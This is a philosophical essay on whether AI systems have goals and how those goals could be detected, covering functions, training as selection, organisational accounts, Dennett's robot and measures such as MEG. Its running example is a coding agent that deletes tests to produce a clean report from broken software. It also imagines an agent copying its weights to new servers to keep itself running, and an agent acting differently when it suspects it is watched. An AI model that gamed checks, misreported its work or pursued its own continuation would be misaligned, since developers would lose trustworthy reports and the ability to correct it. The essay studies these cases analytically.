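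The marble is harder to exclude on McShea's account, because the bowl and gravity guide it from wherever it is. Babcock and McShea accept a similar consequence in an essay that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes, writing that field theory "even explains falling rocks". McShea (2023) also concludes in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree, which Pittendrigh's contemporaries wanted to deny.

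The bacterium passes the test for goal-directedness more convincingly. It swims in straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. While the sugar concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer. It can make its way to the sugar from any starting point, and back again if a current sweeps it away. In McShea's terms, the sugar gradient is the field and the tumbling provides the freedom.

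If an experimenter adds a chemical that activates the same receptors as sugar but that the bacterium can't digest, the bacterium swims towards it just as persistently. Its goal might be sugar, or it might be anything that activates the receptors, and we couldn't tell which by observing the bacterium in ordinary water.

The coding agent also has plasticity, since it can get the tests to pass by installing a library, repairing code or deleting the checks, and persistence, since it repaired what the new library broke. However, working software, passing tests and a clean report usually occur together, so its behaviour on an ordinary night fits all three goals.

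McShea's account also does not specify what the agent's field would be. *Field goals* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that follows satellite signals, and *Machine wanting* allows the containment to be virtual, so the field does not have to surround the machine physically. The field could be the developer's instruction, which stays in the model's input and affects every output. It could also be the weights, since they affect every output too and McShea speculates that human wants are large fields in the brain. The developer supplied the goal if the field is the instruction, but training supplied it if the field is the weights.

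Okasha concludes that attempts to define goals by behaviour have failed. Such definitions include cases like the marble, can't identify a single outcome as the goal, and don't easily account for goals that no longer exist, such as a salmon's stream that has dried up. Okasha finds it more promising to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. This would exclude the marble, but it might also exclude some living processes, because it is controversial whether a tadpole's genes represent a frog.

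### Functions from selection

Other philosophers explained a thing's function by its history. Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function.

This definition also covers too much. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) recounts the philosopher Christopher Boorse's objection that a hose may go on leaking gas because the fumes poison whoever comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan avoid this problem by requiring that functions arise from selection. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts that pumped helped their owners reproduce, which is why hearts exist now. Neander defended this account as an analysis of the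 concept of function, while *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) offers it as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H₂O.

An advantage of the theory is that it allows things to fail at their functions. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. Clouds produce rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that stays dry isn't malfunctioning, because clouds were not selected for making rain.

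### Functions of new things

Selection takes many generations, but in Millikan's account even something that has never existed before can have a function. It gets this *derived function* from whatever produced it.

Honeybees tell each other where nectar is by dancing. A dance may point in a direction that no bee among the hive's ancestors ever indicated, so natural selection can't have favoured that dance. But it did favour the mechanism that matches dances to the location of nectar and so sends other bees there. A new dance therefore has a derived function, such as sending bees south-southwest.

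In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2002) applies the same reasoning to learning. A young sea otter learns to eat what its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a disposition to collect them, and this disposition has the derived function of getting the pup to collect and eat them. Another pup learns to collect abalones by the same mechanism. Millikan thinks that human purposes, and the functions of the tools people make for them, are also derived functions.

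The exact definition, as given by Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, has three conditions. An item has an effect F₂ as a derived function if

1. its producer has both F₁ and F₂ as functions,
2. the producer achieves F₂ by first doing F₁, and
3. the producer made the item in roughly the way it normally does F₁.

We can apply this to the assignment that the coding agent wrote for its helper. Let F₁ be writing assignments and F₂ be fixing bugs. If the coding agent has both functions, the assignment has the derived function of helping to fix the bug, although its text doesn't mention a bug. When the helper keeps searching after the bug is gone, it follows the text but no longer serves the assignment's function.

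This only moves the question back a step, because the coding agent must have got its own functions from somewhere.

### Training as a selection process

Training is one possible source of goals that nobody intended. Rosa Cao writes that in machine learning, an objective function takes the place of the fitness function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can give something a function, just as natural selection can. Both processes make features persist because of their effects and produce complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

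Butlin extends the biological account to artificial systems by comparing training to natural selection. In both processes, a system receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect that environment, and feedback determines which of the system's features persist. The analogy is imperfect, since natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population while training changes the weights of a single system. Butlin still thinks it is close enough for weights to have functions.

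Goals require more than functions do. Butlin grants the image classifier AlexNet functions but no goals. AlexNet learned from feedback that gave the correct label for the picture it had just seen. Its answers did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of something later. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score, is different because a move that scores no points may lead to a position where the system can score.

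DQN learns with a method that keeps an estimate Q of the future reward to expect from each action in each state. After every action, the training program moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the reward for the action, and γ is a discount factor. Suppose a small coding system first installs a library, for a reward of 0, and then runs the tests, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the exercise. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update adds the whole error to the estimate.

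| | Error for installing | Error for running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First exercise | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Second exercise | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

After the second exercise, the estimate for installing is 9, although installing has never earned a reward. The system now favours installing because of what it leads to. Butlin holds that a system has goals if its outputs come from learning that is sensitive to how actions lead to outcomes, and that it still has those goals after training stops, because the training explains why it acts as it does.

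In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning over many steps would meet Butlin's condition that outputs affect later inputs. Companies mostly train such agents with methods other than DQN, but Butlin also accepts methods that only record how much reward followed each action.

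Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, and this standard comes from the reward. On this account, the CoinRun agent fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin, but the definition doesn't help predict where the agent will run.

Butlin attributes goals to whole systems and only functions to their parts. Okasha points out that we can treat an organism as pursuing one overall goal only if its traits mostly work together. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing serves the parasite, although the ant's foraging still serves the ant. If training has left a model with habits that conflict like this, the model may have no single overall objective.

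### Training or the designer's intention

A different view is that AI systems get their functions from people. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it for something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it to predict words. The functions of the system's parts are whatever they do that contributes to its deployment function.

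The philosopher Hurshman objected that engineers can't give a function to parts of a neural network they don't understand. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because some of its minerals form plates that stop cracks. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that lasted in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming plates.

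Whether a habit has a function can depend on whether functions come from training or from users' intentions. Suppose the coding agent learned to delete the checks because doing so earned rewards during training. If functions come from training, the habit has the function of producing clean reports, because that is why it persisted. The habit has no function if functions come from the people who use the agent to get working software, since it doesn't help them get it. The two accounts can also differ when the agent's use changes. A hospital that starts using the agent to sort records immediately gives it a new deployment function, while its training history stays the same.

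One argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study a model's internals usually want to know how it performs the tasks people now use it for. But they may also want to know why the agent deletes checks, which its history of rewards explains better than its users' intentions do. Intentions may not even settle the functions of ordinary objects. Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that these also depend on history, as Millikan's theory would suggest.

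Philosophers who explain functions by their history disagree about a similar case. Nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine in the brain without the experience of reward that normally triggers it, and this strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking the drug. According to Roloff, Justin Garson and David Papineau say that this behaviour has the function of obtaining the drug, because a learning process selected it for doing so. They deny that it could derive this function from the normal operation of the learning system. Roloff replies that the brain connections behind the behaviour still have derived functions, because Millikan's definition also covers things produced in only *roughly* the normal way. Roloff argues that otherwise a false belief could not count as a belief.

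Deleting checks to earn a reward is much like taking the drug. If we follow Garson and Papineau, the deletion succeeds at its function when the report is clean. If we instead apply Roloff's definition and treat training as a tool that developers built to produce useful software, the deletion's derived function is to help produce such software, and it fails at that function.

The choice between the two views of functions matters less for the CoinRun agent. Running to the right persisted in training because it led to the coin, and the designers also wanted the agent to reach the coin, so reaching it is the function of running right on either view. Millikan allows a trait to have several functions in a series, so reaching the end of the level can be an intermediate function at most. Neither view captures the fact that the agent keeps heading for the end when the coin is elsewhere.

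### Doubles and imitators

If functions depend on history, two identical things can differ in their functions. Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by chance to form an exact double of you. The double's heart would pump, but it would have no function, because it has no ancestors and nothing with a function produced it. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. The heart has every outward mark of purpose, and in the real world those marks are reliable evidence of the right history, but on this view purpose depends on the history itself.

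The problem is less far-fetched for AI systems. A developer can record what a system trained by reinforcement learning does in each situation, then train a second system to imitate it. Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because the imitator's training was not sensitive to what its actions lead to. On Millikan's theory, the imitator may have goals too, since copying can pass functions on. But on Butlin's view, two coding systems could delete the same checks in the same way, and an inspector would need their training records to find out which of them had a goal. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to predict what the systems will do next.

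### How the accounts classify three kinds of aim

Suppose the coding agent's specified objective is to earn reward for passing tests, its planned subgoal is to install the library, and its unspecified learned goal is to produce a clean report.

| Account | Reward for passing tests | Installing the library | Clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerhoff and Nagel | A goal only if the agent's behaviour keeps returning to it | A goal for as long as the agent works around obstacles to it | A goal, if the agent works around obstacles to it |
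| McShea | A goal only if something that guides the agent embodies it | A goal, if the plan in the model's input guides later steps | A goal, if the weights guide the agent towards it |
| Garson and Papineau | What training selected by | No function of its own if the step is new | A function, if habits persisted because they produced it |
| Millikan | Part of a tool with a function derived from the developers' purposes | A derived function | An outcome that can be a failure, if the habit's derived function is working software |
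| Butlin | The standard for the agent's goal | A means to reward | A means to reward, with no standing as a separate goal |
| Deployment functions | A function only if people also use the agent for it | A function, if it contributes to that use | No function, if it doesn't contribute |

The behavioural accounts are the most useful for predicting what the agent will do, because they don't depend on what anyone wrote down. But they give an inspector no basis for saying that the agent has failed when it reliably produces clean reports from broken software. To say that, the inspector has to attribute a function to the agent and decide whether that function comes from its training or from the people who built and use it.

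## Whether a machine's goals can be its own

If the coding agent's functions come from its training or its users, they come from outside the agent, so it may seem that none of its goals are its own. Philosophers distinguish *derived* goals, which a thing has because of someone else's purposes, from *intrinsic* goals, which it has because of its own organisation or needs. A knife is for cutting because people make and use it to cut. A thirsty dog looks for water because its body needs it, whether or not anyone has a use for dogs.

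Many philosophers and biologists think that machines can only have derived goals. Even if they are right, a machine could have goals that no human defined, because a goal can depend on someone's purposes without that person having chosen it. The older legal definitions suggest instead that humans define every goal a machine has.

### Watches and organisms

Immanuel Kant contrasted organisms with artefacts such as watches in 1790. As Nahas explains, Kant thought both have an intricate order that matter would hardly ever fall into by itself. But organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no watch does. Each part of an organism is also a means and an end for the others. A tree's leaves feed its roots, and the roots supply the leaves with water. The wheels of a watch move each other, but they don't make or maintain each other. A watchmaker has to do that, and also gives the watch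 its purpose.

Kant called an organism an "organised and self-organising being". According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, biologists and philosophers who defend the organisational account of goals often cite this phrase as a forerunner of their view.

### Goals as conditions of existence

On the organisational account, a system's goals are the conditions it must maintain to keep existing. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) gives the example of the heart, whose contractions circulate the blood, which keeps the body alive, including the heart. An organism's activity thus helps to maintain the organism. Cutting bread does nothing to maintain a knife, so the knife's goal must come from someone else.

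In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and rivers fill lakes, from which new clouds form. Mossio and Bich see this as a chain of transformations that outside conditions are enough to determine, so they deny that the cycle has a goal, though some philosophers accept that it does. In a living cell, by contrast, certain structures act as *constraints*, which means that they channel a flow of matter or energy, as an enzyme does when it steers a chemical reaction. These structures also depend on each other for their existence, which Mossio and Bich call *closure*.

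They use closure to explain what they find missing in cybernetics, which describes a thermostat's goal and a warm body's goal in the same terms. A body that gets too cold dies, along with the organs that should have warmed it, whereas a thermostat is undamaged when the house freezes.

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, base functions on how a living system currently maintains itself, whereas Millikan bases them on history. On their account, the heart of Millikan's accidental double would have a function from its first beat, because it would be keeping the double alive.

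Critics doubt that self-maintenance is enough for a goal. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, points to autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up the reaction. This has the defining features of autopoiesis, or self-production, but no goal. Closure is a stricter requirement that should exclude such simple cases, but García-Valdecasas finds accounts based on it inconclusive too. Mossio and Bich themselves leave open whether simpler self-organising physical systems can have goals.

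### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turn similar ideas into a test. They say that a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to decide where it begins and ends.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
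- *Normativity*: the system regulates its activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions: it is an individual, it is the source of the movement, and the movement follows a norm of its own. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor doesn't follow any norm of theirs. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own need is met, but the mother is the one acting.

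Asymmetry is the hardest condition to make precise. It can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can we simply measure who influences whom, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore focus on whether the system changes the conditions of the interaction. In simplified form, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment, they write

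dS/dt = F(S, E)
dE/dt = G(S, E)
Δp = H(S)

The first two lines are symmetrical because the system and the environment each affect how the other changes. p is a condition that affects this interaction, such as whether the diver is standing on solid ground. The last line means that the system's own state changes p for a time. The diver's muscles take her off the rock, and then gravity pulls her down.

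Barandiaran and colleagues draw on Hans Jonas to explain why individuality matters. We may count a desk, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace" because it suits us, but not every individual can depend on an observer in this way. The observer would need another observer to make it an individual, and so on without end. Something must therefore be an individual by its own activity. Nahas argues similarly that an artefact has a function because it contributes to some agent's goal, so we can't use artefacts to explain what it is for an agent to have a goal.

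Together, these arguments make a strong case that machines have only derived goals. People build machines to serve human purposes, and the machines don't produce or maintain themselves, so nothing is good or bad for them. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms set from outside, for example by optimising a function it was given.

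Under their definition, however, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* uses the same conditions to examine whether groups, or humans coupled with machines, can be autonomous agents.

### Applying the conditions to the coding agent

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models in *Transforming Agency*. They find that the models do not meet the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

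On individuality, they point out that it is hard to say what the system is. It might be the text being processed, the network that transforms it, or the hardware, which exists whether or not any processing takes place. The coding agent makes this harder, because it may start a helper that runs on the same weights. Whichever we choose, the company maintains it by supplying power and replacing broken disks. A file of weights can sit on a disk for years without changing, whereas a process in an organism tends to run down when it is cut off from the rest.

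The coding agent does better on asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a plain language model as reactive, because a prompt sets it off and it then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to an output. But they grant that memory, planning and tools shift the balance towards the model. The developer started the process with her instruction and was asleep for the rest of it. By installing the library, the agent changed the conditions for everything that happened later that night.

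On normativity, they argue that a language model doesn't set its own goals and that the error measure used to train it is external to its operation. They add that models never realise their mistakes unless prompted. That claim is out of date if "prompted" means a person has to point out the mistake, since the coding agent repaired what its own upgrade had broken. But their more basic point still holds, because a bacterium that keeps failing to find food will die, whereas the agent's weights stay the same whether or not the tests pass.

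On the organisational account, a goal is intrinsic only if the system's own activity maintains the system. A model's existence does depend on its success, because companies withdraw models that perform badly, just as people throw away blunt knives. But in both cases someone else maintains the system, and for a model that is the company.

A future agent might come closer if it earned money, rented servers with it, and copied its weights to new servers before the old ones failed. Its activity would then help keep it in existence. Mossio and Bich think closure outside biology is highly unlikely, but they accept that, on their account, a non-biological system with closure would have goals too. The first goal that could be the agent's own would be to keep itself going, and it would pass a customer's tests to pay for the servers it needed to do so.

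Habits may be another source of norms. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But a web of habits that support each other can form an identity, and actions can then be good or bad for the whole web.

A model in use doesn't develop habits like this, because repeating a behaviour doesn't change its weights. Training can produce something closer. OpenAI trained models on text written by earlier models, whose habit of mentioning goblins shaped that text and so strengthened the habit in later models. But this was a single habit, not a web of habits, and it reinforced itself only because OpenAI kept training models.

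### Jaeger's argument that machines only imitate agency

The biologist Johannes Jaeger goes further. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms only imitate agency and that we should not call them agents at all. They differ from organisms in three ways:

- Organisms produce themselves, while someone else supplies an algorithm's instructions, data and computing environment.
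- In an organism, "software" and "hardware" are inseparable. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are themselves products of those genes, and they fold into working shapes only in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines.
- Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. An algorithm's world consists of well-defined data.

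Jaeger concludes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside". He says we overlook this because developers now code objectives indirectly, through huge datasets and very general training methods. But a language model still has the task its developers gave it, which is to complete phrases by finding patterns in language.

Jaeger's point about self-production is convincing for current systems. Jaeger grants that programs can simulate self-producing processes, but notes that AI developers don't build their systems on such principles. The claim that algorithms can't deal with the ambiguous, ill-defined problems of a large world now looks wrong, because people routinely give coding agents vague instructions and get working software back.

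The claim that goals are imposed from outside conflates what developers train a system to do with what the system learns to pursue. Developers imposed the CoinRun agent's reward, but the agent learned its goal of running to the end of the level. Jaeger is right that the reward came from outside, but knowing this does little to help us predict what the agent will do when someone moves the coin.

### Dennett's robot

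The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the line between derived and intrinsic goals altogether. His main topic was *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a horse. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that human minds have original intentionality, while artefacts have only what they derive from us. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett uses a thought experiment to argue that the same reasoning would make our own intentionality derived, and his argument applies to goals as well.

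Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Your children won't live long enough to look after you, so you need a machine to protect the capsule and supply it with energy. A fixed installation can't move out of the way of a new motorway, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot.

Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must find energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with other robots seeking the same resources. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. Some may even harm you, for example if another robot persuades yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

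According to Dennett's opponents, the robot still has nothing of its own, and only acts *as if* it were planning and deciding. Dennett's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot's goals are all derived, including those it set for itself, because you built it to protect you.
2. Natural selection built us in a similar way. As the biologist Richard Dawkins puts it, we are "survival machines" for our genes.
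3. Our own goals are therefore derived in the same way as the robot's.

Dennett accepts this conclusion and denies that anyone has original intentionality. People can ignore the interests of their genes and choose their own highest good, but the robot can also depart from its mission. Anyone who insists that our goals are still our own can't deny that the robot's goals are its own just because it was built for a purpose.

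The philosopher Fred Dretske disputed the first premise. He thought the robot couldn't have original intentionality when it was first switched on, but could acquire it by learning from its surroundings. On this view, engineers assign functions to the parts they build in, but learning can give the robot's internal states functions that nobody assigned.

Fodor objected that Dretske would need a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when that meaning is fixed. Dennett agrees, and adds the case of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes other eggs out of the nest. This behaviour has a purpose even though the cuckoo never learned it.

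A language model's learning period often has a fairly clear end, because the company stops training before it releases the model. Fodor's objection that learning has no such end is therefore less of a problem for Dretske here. But the company also chooses the rewards, and Dretske would have to explain why what the model learns from them counts as its own.

Dennett himself points out a weakness in the second premise. Nobody designed us with foresight, as you designed the robot, and genes have no real purposes, so it is hard to see how our purposes could derive from them. He replies that natural selection can favour a design for a reason without anything representing that reason. In *Postscript, 1994*, he recalls his surprise that philosophers simply dismissed the survival-machine idea, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

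An opponent may still think that a goal is derived only if someone had it in mind. On that view, some goals of trained systems aren't derived either, because developers have a reward in mind but may not know what goal training will produce. In this respect, the CoinRun agent's tendency to run to the end is more like a product of natural selection than like the robot's mission.

A supporter of the organisational account can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. On this account, whether a system has intrinsic goals depends on how it maintains itself now, not on how it came to exist. Evolution explains why a dog has kidneys, but the kidneys keep the dog alive today. By the same reasoning, the robot is a borderline case, because it must find energy to keep working but Dennett doesn't describe it as making its own parts. If you added a workshop where it made and replaced all its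 parts, a supporter would probably have to grant it intrinsic goals, even though you built it to protect yourself. The coding agent, on this view, lacks intrinsic goals because of how it works, not because people made it.

Dennett would also deny that there is always a fact about which goal a system has. He describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where a quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight. If the new owner chose the machine to accept quarter-balboas, it now makes a mistake whenever it accepts an American quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks human thoughts get their meaning in the same way.

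### Why reasoning is not enough for wanting

In *Machine wanting*, McShea argues that wants, preferences and cares are physical things, not ideas or propositions. In his view, no chain of pure logic can end in a want, so a machine that only performs logic will never want anything. McShea (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, argues that all of people's deliberate thoughts and actions likewise depend on processes closer to emotion than to reason.

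The coding agent's log may contain the sentence "The library is outdated, so I should install a newer one." That sentence leads to an installation only because something in the system favours getting the tests to pass. A model without that tendency could write the same sentence and then do nothing.

This argument doesn't rule out machines wanting things, because it applies only to machines that run on pure logic. A language model's trained weights make some outputs more likely than others before it has written any reasoning. McShea thinks that to build machines that behave as we do, we would first need to understand how larger fields guide goal-directed things. His account doesn't require a goal-directed thing to be alive or to make its own parts. Even a bacterium is guided by a field outside it, so guidance from outside doesn't distinguish machines from organisms.

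### Derived goals that nobody chose

Suppose that Dennett is wrong and machines have only derived goals. While you are asleep, the robot protecting you forms an alliance and spends eighty years building a dam to secure its energy supply. Its goal of building the dam is derived from your wish for protection. But you didn't choose that goal, you wouldn't have listed it among the robot's objectives beforehand, and you may be appalled by it when you wake up.

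The reverse is also possible, as when a doctor tells a patient to walk for an hour every day and the patient adopts this goal to stay healthy. The doctor chose the goal, but it is now the patient's own. Whether a goal is derived is therefore a separate question from whether a human chose its content.

The CoinRun agent's goal is hard to classify. Running to the end of the level does nothing to keep the agent in existence, so the goal isn't intrinsic on the organisational account. It also isn't what the designers wanted when the coin is somewhere else. We can still call the goal derived, because it arose from training that served the designers' purposes, but "derived" then means only that someone's purposes played a part in the goal's history, not that anyone intended the goal.

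The organisational account gives good reasons to think that today's AI agents have nothing of their own at stake in their work. This would matter to an argument that shutting an agent down harms it. It doesn't help an inspector who wants to know why the tests passed, because an agent with derived goals can delete the checks as effectively as one with goals of its own.

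## Tests for what an AI system's goals are

A rule about an AI system's goals is of little use unless someone can identify them. The European Commission accepts that an observer can deduce implicit objectives from behaviour, but its guidelines give no method for doing so. An inspector who wants to know why the coding agent deleted the checks could watch what it does in chosen situations, or examine the network's internal activity while it works. Researchers have developed methods of both kinds, so far mostly on imaginary mice, small game-playing networks and language models in very simple worlds.

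### Predicting a system from its goals

Most behavioural methods start from what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, in which we predict it from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Dennett thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

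Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, adapt three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which leaves the stone's parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at the set temperature". For the network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

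They then turned this comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One group of models, the "devices", picks each move by a fixed rule about what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The other group, the "agents", heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both can make mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

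P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device models by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent models by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent models when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule would have been very unlikely to get it there.

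In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon but turned round and went to the green one. Agent models that allowed for a change of goal did much better than the device models, but those that didn't did worse. The triangle's moves were the same in both cases, so whether it was judged to be an agent depended on whether the observer considered that its goal might change.

The calculation also estimates which balloon the triangle is heading for, but it could not identify which one while the triangle was in a corridor that led to several. The coding agent's goal is similarly unclear from its work on an ordinary night.

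### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this comparison covers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't do anything different if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

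In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The two numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has learned about the change. The mouse would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the wrong side. A mouse that kept going right in both cases would not be going right for the sake of the cheese.

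A thermostat isn't an agent under this test, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, where a trained policy with frozen weights generally fails the test on its own, but the policy and its training process together pass it.

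A coding agent also has frozen weights, but it can read, so an inspector could tell it that deleting a check will no longer produce a clean report and see whether it stops deleting checks. If it stops, it was probably deleting them to get a clean report. This is close to Ward and colleagues' test for intentions and can mislead in the same way, since the agent might have stopped because it took the message as a hint that someone is watching.

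### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the result also depends on which parts of the causal model a researcher labels as "mechanisms", and that nothing in the test determines this. Their version of the mouse counts as an agent only when the labels are included, although the situation is the same. They propose a score instead, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal.

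The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to study and a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function U.
2. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) Each of these policies describes an agent that pursues the goal with a certain degree of success and has no other tendencies.
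3. Find the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract how well we would have predicted the system by treating all its options as equally likely.

For a single decision with n options, this gives

MEG = max over m of E[log m(choice | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here m stands for the policies from the second step, and E is the average over the situations the system meets and the choices it makes. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

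The second step includes imperfect policies because an agent can have a goal and still make mistakes. If it included only the perfect policy, any mistake would have a probability of zero, so a single one would rule out the goal.

Suppose a system chooses between two options, one of which is rewarded, and picks the rewarded one 80% of the time. We can try out several policies as predictions, using base-2 logarithms so that the result is in bits:

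| Chance that the policy picks the rewarded option | Average log probability of the system's choices | Score above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.76 | 0.24 |
| 80% | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.79 | 0.21 |

The best prediction is 80%, so the system scores about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues work through the same case with a mouse that goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. They get 0.19, which is the same score measured with natural logarithms. A system that always picks the rewarded option scores 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

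A system that picks the rewarded option only 20% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, because avoiding the reward this consistently is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. An inspector would need that version, because otherwise an agent that reliably ruins software would look strongly directed towards working software.

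The method also works when nobody knows the goal. A program searches a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. The class has to leave out goals such as "do exactly what this system does", which would fit any predictable system perfectly. When a neural network represents the possible goals, the search may miss the best one, so the true score could be higher.

In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal area while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four, the score of the best possible agent for the specified goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (in natural-log units), because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. But when the program searched for the goal that best fit the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked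 aimed at only those. The best-fitting goal can therefore differ from the specified one even if the agent does exactly what its designers wanted.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the final outcome. Suppose the coding agent can win its developer's approval only through the test report. If it wants approval, it will score at least as high for the report, so we can't tell from the score which of the two it wants for its own sake.

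The score also depends heavily on what researchers measure. If they don't think of the right goal, a highly goal-directed system may score close to zero. Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for anything complicated. The score only covers situations where researchers observe the system. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, "reach the coin" and "run to the end" would have scored about equally well.

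### How hard language models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question. They took the goal from the prompt and measured how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For instance, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model's ability to measure blocks would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm. It scores 0.5 because its average is halfway between the other two heights. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

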